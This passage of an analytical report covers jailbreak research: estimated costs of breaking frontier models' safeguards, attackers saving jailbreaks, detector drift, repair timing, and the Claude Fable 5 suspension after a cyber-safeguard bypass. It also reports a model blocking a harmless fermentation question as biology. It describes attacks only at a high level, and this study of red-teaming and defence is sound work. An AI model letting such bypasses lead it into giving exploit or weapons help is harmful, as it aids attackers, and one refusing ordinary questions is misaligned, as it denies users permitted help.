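That figure is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent. If a fraction q of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of seeing none in n attempts would be about exp(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. After 1,000 failures, q is probably below 0.3%, which means an attacker would need more than 300 attempts on average to find one. Timm and colleagues use the same rule to calculate a cost. A lucky attacker could pay much less than the average, and the estimate covers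 only attacks built from the same set of techniques.

The averages of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so they also don't measure the cost of a first success, which may be all an attacker needs. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries random attacks in turn, screens each one cheaply and stops at the first that passes a full test. This estimate accounts for many of the successes being near-copies of each other.

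| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

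The dollar amounts depend heavily on how they are calculated. For Grok's cyber safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24 per jailbreak. An attacker's first jailbreak would cost an estimated $206, or $954 without the cheap screening. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

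The cost of finding a gap is still more informative than a pass-or-fail result. Davies says his team has broken every model it has tried to test, so all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test. Assessors can compare the cost with what the attackers in a threat model could afford. They can also use it to estimate λ. For example, if outsiders spent $28,400 a month on searching and each discovery cost $14,200, they would find two gaps a month.

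These prices, however, apply only to the time of testing and to one kind of search. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better on well-defended models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and that an alleged narrow jailbreak had led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and counted individual harmful answers instead of universal jailbreaks. It confirmed 620 such answers from Fable 5, on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

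The price of breaking a model's safeguards also changes from one version to the next, and it doesn't always rise. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model did the same or worse. The automated study confirmed 1,282 harmful answers on Fable 5.1, about twice as many as on Fable 5, despite using half as many families of attack. Once OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, FAR.AI's July result for Sol no longer described OpenAI's newest model. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, which would show how the price changes over time.

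Even for a fixed version of a model, one test may miss how robustness to jailbreaks differs across the conditions in which people use it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) argues that results from a model's ordinary operating state may not hold in other states, and that evaluators should also report how much robustness varies.

The price of getting an answer also doesn't show how useful the answer is. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that one group of researchers found jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. He concludes that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken models giving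 bad answers.

### Methods that attackers keep back

These tests can't count methods that attackers have found but not yet used. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that attackers may save their best methods for stronger models. A developer can more easily discover and block a jailbreak once someone has used it. If a method could earn $100 on today's model and $200 on a more capable one, an attacker might prefer to wait.

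The essay models this choice with two quantities. The half-life h is the time after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and τ is the time in which model capabilities double. After a wait of Δ months, the jailbreak works with probability 2^(−Δ/h) and is worth 1 + Δ/τ times as much as it is today. Its expected value is therefore

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

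Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

The essay suggests setting τ to 4.3 months, which the research organisation METR measured as the recent doubling time of the length of tasks that models can complete. Waiting then raises the expected value only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is 4.4 months, which raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months, which raises it by 90%, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then.

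Real attackers may be less patient than those in the model. If a criminal group values money a month from now 10% less than money today, the best time to wait before using a jailbreak with a one-year half-life falls from 13 months to about two. In the model, attackers also use a jailbreak only once, but real attackers may be able to use it quietly now and still use it later. The value of misuse may not grow in step with capability doublings, and could level off in some fields and rise faster in others.

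The essay offers no direct evidence that attackers are waiting, although its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. Developers could look for evidence by testing older models with each new jailbreak that appears on a strong model. If it works on them too, someone could have used it earlier. A single case would prove little, because the person who used the jailbreak may have only just found it.

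A burst of such methods after each large gain in capability would suggest more strongly that attackers had been holding them back. But a stronger model may also attract skilled people who had no interest in the previous one, which would raise E(t) even if no one had held anything back. To tell these explanations apart, developers could search old logs for isolated trials of the same method. Seized files showing when an attacker first had the method would be better evidence.

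If attackers are saving their methods for a later model, a low rate of observed failures on today's model is weak evidence about the next one. A developer might see one serious bypass a year and expect the same again, while attackers hold back a dozen other methods until there is a model worth attacking. Several failures could then occur close together after the next release, even if the safeguards were as good as before. Fast repair would make this less likely. Jailbreaks would stop working sooner, so attackers would have a reason to use them earlier, and developers would see them earlier.

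### Detectors that go out of date

When someone finds a new jailbreak, developers can update a separate detector that screens users' prompts, which is faster and cheaper than retraining a large model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly such a detector goes out of date and how much regular updates help.

Piet and colleagues' dataset covers ten months of 2023 and contains about 3,900 dated jailbreak prompts and 19,650 dated harmless ones. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from internet forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have used each day, based on a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers sampled ten a day from the 76 methods on the site. They weighted half of the choices towards methods with the most votes, as a novice might, and half towards those gaining votes fastest, as an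 experienced user might.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If a developer had measured the detector only at the start, the result would have been accurate at the time but soon far too optimistic.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. They compared the results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning the detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand. This rate has to be low because most prompts are harmless. Even at 0.1%, a service with ten million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

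| Detector, at 0.1% false alarms | Jailbreaks missed | Missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% | 420 |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% | 30 |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.3% | 30 |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly. The detector recognised most new versions while they still resembled old ones, and was then retrained on them. But it needed enough correctly labelled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of such data instead of a month, it could no longer reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with no retraining.

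Retraining also did little against completely new kinds of attack. The researchers tested the detector on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second system, which retried apparently successful jailbreaks with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the detector did, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new threats for human analysts.

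These error rates are unlikely to apply directly to a service in 2026, because the data are three years old, partly simulated, and limited to single-prompt attacks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could change methods abruptly, or try to corrupt its retraining by submitting examples that it would mislabel. The study therefore supports the claim that an unchanged detector gets worse more strongly than the claim that automatic retraining will always keep it up to date.

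### The race between discovery and repair

How often a system has an open gap depends on how frequently gaps appear and how long each one lasts. Let them appear at random at a steady rate λ, and let each stay open for an average time T. The expected number open at any moment is λT. If gaps appear independently of one another, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of zero is exp(−λT). At least one gap is therefore open for a fraction

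1 − exp(−λT)

of the time. With two gaps a month and repair in a quarter of a month, λT is 0.5, and the system has an open gap 39% of the time. With repair in a thirtieth of a month, or about a day, the figure falls to 6%.

| New gaps per month | Each open for a month | Each open for a quarter of a month | Each open for a thirtieth of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 86% | 39% | 6% |
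| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 49% |

If search effort rises tenfold after release and the cost per discovery stays the same, the developer has to repair gaps ten times faster to keep exposure at the same level. An estimate of the separate repairs needed would be too high if it were based on a cost per discovery such as FAR.AI's $58, because many of the jailbreaks FAR.AI found were variations on the same idea and one repair might block them all.

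T is measured from when an attacker can use the gap, even if the developer learns of it later. If the developer takes three weeks to notice a gap and one day to fix it, halving the repair time barely shortens T. AI Frontiers argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and these would let repairs begin sooner. Sharing a jailbreak publicly makes it available to more attackers but also brings it to the developer's attention. A gap may stay open for much longer if the method for exploiting it circulates privately.

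A few slow repairs can greatly increase the average repair time. If a developer takes one day to fix nine out of every ten gaps but 90 days to fix the tenth, the average is 9.9 days. With two new gaps a month, at least one would be open 48% of the time, compared with 6% if the developer fixed every gap in a day. Some gaps may stay open because the developer doesn't consider them urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, one developer replied that the problem wasn't on its roadmap, while another treated similar outputs as a top priority.

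Repairs can also make a model less useful, because blocking a wide range of requests around a dangerous subject blocks harmless ones too. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. He thinks such broad restrictions can work for biology but not for hacking, because legitimate programming is too similar to writing malicious software and is a large part of the developers' business.

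The formula gives the chance that someone who attacks at a random moment will find a gap open. A patient attacker can instead wait for one to appear. With an average of two new gaps a month, there is an 86% chance of at least one new gap in any given month, however quickly the developer repairs it. If the attacker needs a gap for only an hour, cutting the repair time from a week to a day offers little protection. The developer would have to make gaps rarer or harder to find.

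There is some evidence that safeguards are becoming harder to break. Davies says his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another, released six months later. The team broke the first with a public method it already knew, so part of the difference came from closing a familiar gap. He attributes the improvement more to investment in safeguards than to the models' greater intelligence. In a 2026 interview, Gleave said he thought a determined expert needed weeks to break the best-defended models. He had believed for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders can have it when trying to stop a model from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation.

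Davies is more cautious and says developers are still a long way from solving the problem, because his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. Both men expect attacks to take more skill, and they disagree mainly about how much defenders can achieve. Gleave's optimism doesn't extend to open-weight models, and he says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a new one.

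### Whether repairs can cover every attack

With a constant rate of new gaps, developers never finish their repairs. They might finish if the number of possible attacks were limited and each repair lasted. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a paper from October, prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover every attack in a finite set under three assumptions:

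1. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being among those the defender discovers, where ε is greater than zero.
2. The defender's repair works by the next round.
3. Later updates preserve all earlier repairs.

Each attack survives a round undiscovered with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that at least one of N attacks survives t rounds is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^t, which approaches zero as t grows, however large N is.

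Covering every attack may take a long time. The paper's formula gives 991 rounds to be 95% sure of covering 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round. That is almost three years of daily testing or 19 years of weekly testing. Repairs that stop a whole family of related attacks are much more efficient. If each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random and each repair blocks only that attack, the expected time to finish is about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks belong to ten families of equal size and each repair blocks a whole family, the expected time falls to about 29 rounds.

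The conclusion changes when the set of attacks is infinite. Longer conversations, new tools and outside documents keep adding possible attacks, so Majumdar and Chavan also consider a set that grows without limit. Under similar assumptions, the defender eventually covers any particular attack but may never have all of them covered at once. For example, if the attacks form an endless numbered list and the defender repairs the next one each day, attack 500 is safe from day 500 onwards, but attack 501 is still open that day. Some attack remains open at any finite time if the defender has covered only a finite number by then. A single repair that covered an infinite family of attacks could avoid this, if such a repair were possible.

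The first two assumptions can be relaxed. Repairs can sometimes fail, provided each attempt has a minimum chance of success and failed attempts do no damage, because the defender can try again. The chance of discovery can also fall over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. A chance proportional to 1/t is still enough, but one proportional to 1/t² may leave an attack open forever.

Developers can be less confident that earlier repairs will last. The mixed results for Grok 4.5 and Fable 5.1 suggest that protection can weaken from one version to the next, although neither study tracked individual repairs. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of old attacks and testing every update against all of them. The collection should also include harmless prompts that the system must still answer, since otherwise a developer could pass the test by blocking everything. This test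 can show that the system still stops the attacks in the collection, but not that it stops all their variations.

The paper then uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, to work out how much a defender should spend. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding gaps before attackers do, at rate m, and on repairing them after a successful attack, at rate μ. The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort to put into searching. If that effort would find a gap at rate s, the attacker finds it first with probability s/(s + m), and the compromise then lasts 1/μ on average. Attackers give up when mμ is high enough to make searching unprofitable. This threshold is higher when a compromise is worth more to them or when searching costs less.

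In this game, cheaper repair can make compromises shorter without making them less frequent, because the defender buys faster repair and spends less on finding gaps in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who can invest in both has the same 58% chance of compromise as one who can invest only in finding gaps, but the expected time in a compromised state is 0.25 units instead of 0.58. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the results don't predict outcomes for any real system. Shorter compromises may greatly limit the damage from an attacker who needs continued access to a model, but they do little against one who needs a single answer.

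## Claude Fable 5: release, suspension and return in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the model's cyber safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic had published a detailed assessment of the safeguards on the day of release, so its claims can be compared with what happened in the first weeks of use.

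### What Anthropic claimed at release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. In Fable 5, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block them. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones.

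Anthropic wrote in its launch post that an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, supports this but shows that the hours are an estimate. Participants had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believed took on the order of 1,000 hours. At about 36 seconds per attempt, many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

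Those participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers could do.

The testers found narrower jailbreaks, including two from bounty participants that each unlocked a single, fairly simple task. Within a few hours, AISI got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. AISI couldn't reliably get the model to complete long attacks, and was still testing when Anthropic released it.

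Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to stop every jailbreak. It aimed to make serious jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone could use them at scale.

### From the directive to the return

On 12 June, engineers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, reported the bypass to the US Commerce Department without first taking it to Anthropic, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government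 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded that his own access ended at 9:59 p.m.

The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop a new technique.

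### What the parties said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the affair a misunderstanding. The company said the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by leading developers.

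By 30 June, Anthropic had reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work within the buffer.

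Most of what is known about Amazon's position comes from Anthropic and the press. Amazon's researchers considered the finding serious enough to report to the government, and the company later helped Anthropic review the evidence and draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Neither action shows whether Amazon wanted or expected a suspension.

The government gave little public explanation. According to Anthropic, the letter containing the order cited national security but gave no details. When the controls ended, the Miami Herald reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

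### Did the risk change, or the government's tolerance?

The assessment arguably missed a risk that showed up in use. Outsiders got past the safeguards within days, and Anthropic had to train a new classifier. Anthropic's July list of uses it expected Fable 5 to block included exploit development, so the exploit demonstration looks like a safeguard failure, even if it gave attackers no uplift.

But the assessment had not gone out of date, because the gap already existed on 9 June. Anthropic had told readers to expect narrow jailbreaks, and the bypass doesn't contradict its claim about universal ones. The bypass also doesn't test the estimate of "several days", because Anthropic's account doesn't include how long Amazon's researchers spent searching. The assessment left out how soon somebody would report a bypass and what would happen then.

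Anthropic says that the assessment was right and the bypass was narrow. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's particular results added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. A more informative test would apply the technique to flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most and the government's response outsized, but admitted to very limited knowledge of the details.

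The government may also have become less willing to accept a risk that had barely changed. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which suggests a concern that went beyond one bypass. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The settlement also went well beyond fixing the bypass, with Anthropic promising the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

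However, the order came on the same day as Amazon's report, so officials may have been reacting to new information with the same tolerance for risk as before. They had published no threshold that would show whether their tolerance had changed. In either case, the most plausible explanation is that the bypass was narrow and the government had little tolerance for even a narrow one. Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers gained little from the bypass, so it doesn't easily explain a worldwide shutdown on its own.

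### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

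- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Amazon's bypass, which led to the shutdown of Anthropic's own product, would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic helped to write the scale, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

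The scale accounts for time in one respect, because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same result would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

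Ratings against this moving baseline measure the risk one jailbreak adds, which can be very different from the total risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a weaker model, a jailbreak of a stronger model scores zero, however much damage that help does. As public tools improve, ratings could fall while attacks become more common.

Discoverability is the criterion that comes closest to measuring spread. A technique scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. But the criterion measures how available the technique is when assessors rate it, and doesn't estimate how quickly it will spread.

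None of the four criteria measures how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak. Assessors may raise a rating if no fix is possible in the near term, but they don't have to. Two jailbreaks could therefore have the same rating even if the developer can fix one in a day and needs 90 days for the other. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, but it set no deadline for completing the fix.

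In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. It scores four factors from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope make up a severity score, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood score, which does not give a probability for a stated period. Repair time is still not a factor. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet. It is inviting comments until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

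### Where to report a jailbreak

Better reporting channels might have brought Amazon's finding to Anthropic sooner. Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave write in AI Frontiers that many researchers have no suitable place to report jailbreaks. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting them. Their programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks required participants to sign confidentiality agreements that could prevent them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

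After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but note that it is unpaid and covers only cyber misuse.

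They want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading rules and accept reports all year. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak and notify governments and all affected developers at the same time, under a temporary embargo. An early tool, FLARE-AI, already sends reports to CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988.

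Under such a system, Anthropic would have received Amazon's report at the same time as the Commerce Department. The government could still have ordered a suspension that evening, but it would have had an independent rating to consult. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. Forecasters need these figures, which outsiders rarely have.

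### A forecast for 9 June

A useful forecast would have given the chance that someone would report a bypass within a month, its likely severity and the expected repair time. Anthropic had enough evidence to estimate that chance roughly, because the bounty had produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. If outsiders spent only another 1,000 comparable hours during the first month and found gaps independently at the same rate, the chance of at least one more was about 86%. A forecaster could have put the figure well above 90%, because Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and AISI had succeeded within hours.

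The same evidence is much less informative about universal jailbreaks. None was found in 1,000 hours, and the rule behind FAR.AI's cost estimates allows a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one in the next 1,000 hours, but the true rate could also be close to zero. The result was therefore compatible with almost any chance of a universal jailbreak in the first month, and a forecaster would have had to rely on judgement, including about AISI's partial progress.

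| Question for the first month | Evidence on 9 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone report a narrow bypass? | Two from the bounty, and others from outside testers | Amazon reported one by 12 June |
| Will someone report a universal jailbreak? | None from the bounty, but AISI had made progress | Anthropic knew of none by 30 June |
| How long will a repair take? | Anthropic promised to act quickly but gave no figure | At most 18 days after the order |
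| Will a government restrict access? | Anthropic published no estimate | The US government did so on 12 June |

FAR.AI's test in July also found no universal jailbreak, which makes a very high rate less plausible in hindsight.

The 18 days include negotiations with the government, so Anthropic needed at most that long to build and test the classifier. If a service stayed online, and such gaps appeared at random times, two a month on average, and each stayed open for 18 days, at least one would be open about 70% of the time. Withdrawing the model closed this gap within hours of the order, but it also took the model away from legitimate users.

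A forecast would also have needed precise definitions. A forecast of "a bypass rated CJS-1 or higher" would probably not have covered Amazon's finding, while one of "any bypass reported to a government" would have. Someone who forecast only severe jailbreaks could have been right about the technical risk and still failed to foresee the shutdown.

The chance of government action was the hardest to estimate because there was little precedent for such a recall. Even without that estimate, a published forecast that a narrow bypass was almost certain within a month would have given Anthropic and the government a reason to agree beforehand which findings justified a repair within a planned time and which justified a suspension.

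## How wider access and outside defences change the risk

The risk from an AI system also depends on changes that its developer doesn't control. When one developer restricts a capability, the people it excludes can still get that capability once other companies release models with similar abilities. Potential victims also repair their software, train their staff and prepare for attacks. In the formula risk(t) = a(t) × p(t) × d(t), wider access mainly raises the rate of attempts, a(t). Better defences lower the chance of success, p(t), or the damage, d(t).

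### How far open-weight models lag behind

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private. Open-weight models tend to reach the same level some months later, and the lag gives a rough estimate of when a capability will become available without enforceable safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favours a short lag, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled estimates. When the researchers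 required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the estimated lag grew to six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag for hacking alone at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It gave them 70 tasks that each required a particular skill, and also had them attempt long attacks in simulated networks.

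The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. In a simulated 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. A separate study by Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months on cyber, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

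| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability of the best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2: 4 months; V4-Pro: 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2: just under 7 months; V4-Pro: over 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks that models can complete | 5.7 months |
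| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Individual benchmarks can give very different estimates of the lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this test showed no lag. On ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four to five months before GLM-5.3's release, built 56. But Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so these scores may be a poor guide to its other abilities.

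The true lag could also be longer than the averages. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If Epoch AI's estimate had the same bias, the lag would be nearly eight months. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

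A forecaster should therefore use a range and not assume that every new open-weight model will keep pace. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The cyber results don't show how long the lag is in biology.

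### Access widens in several steps

Releasing an open-weight model can make a capability much cheaper as well as easier to obtain. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time, and calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference between Opus 4.6 ($15.17) and GLM-5.2 ($6.12) was smaller. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so attackers who run a model on their own hardware will have different costs.

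The safeguards on open-weight models provide little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in the comparison. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Developers also can't repair the safeguards on copies already downloaded.

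Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release, because they can jailbreak a closed model or steal its parameters. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Other attackers have to wait longer because they can't afford the hardware large models need. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. A forecast should therefore let the number of potential attackers rise in steps, and the largest step may come some time after the first open-weight release.

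### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change, and compare limiting what systems can do or who can use them to cutting emissions. Controlling access becomes harder as costs fall. They cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. To keep controlling access, governments would eventually have to supervise a very large number of small developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider neither practical nor desirable.

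Their framework follows a chain of events from development and diffusion to use, initial harm and wider impact. Society can adapt at each of the last three stages. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing e-mails that trick employees into giving away access to secret documents:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping employees' contact details private. This lowers a(t).
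- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and letting few of them open sensitive files. This lowers p(t).
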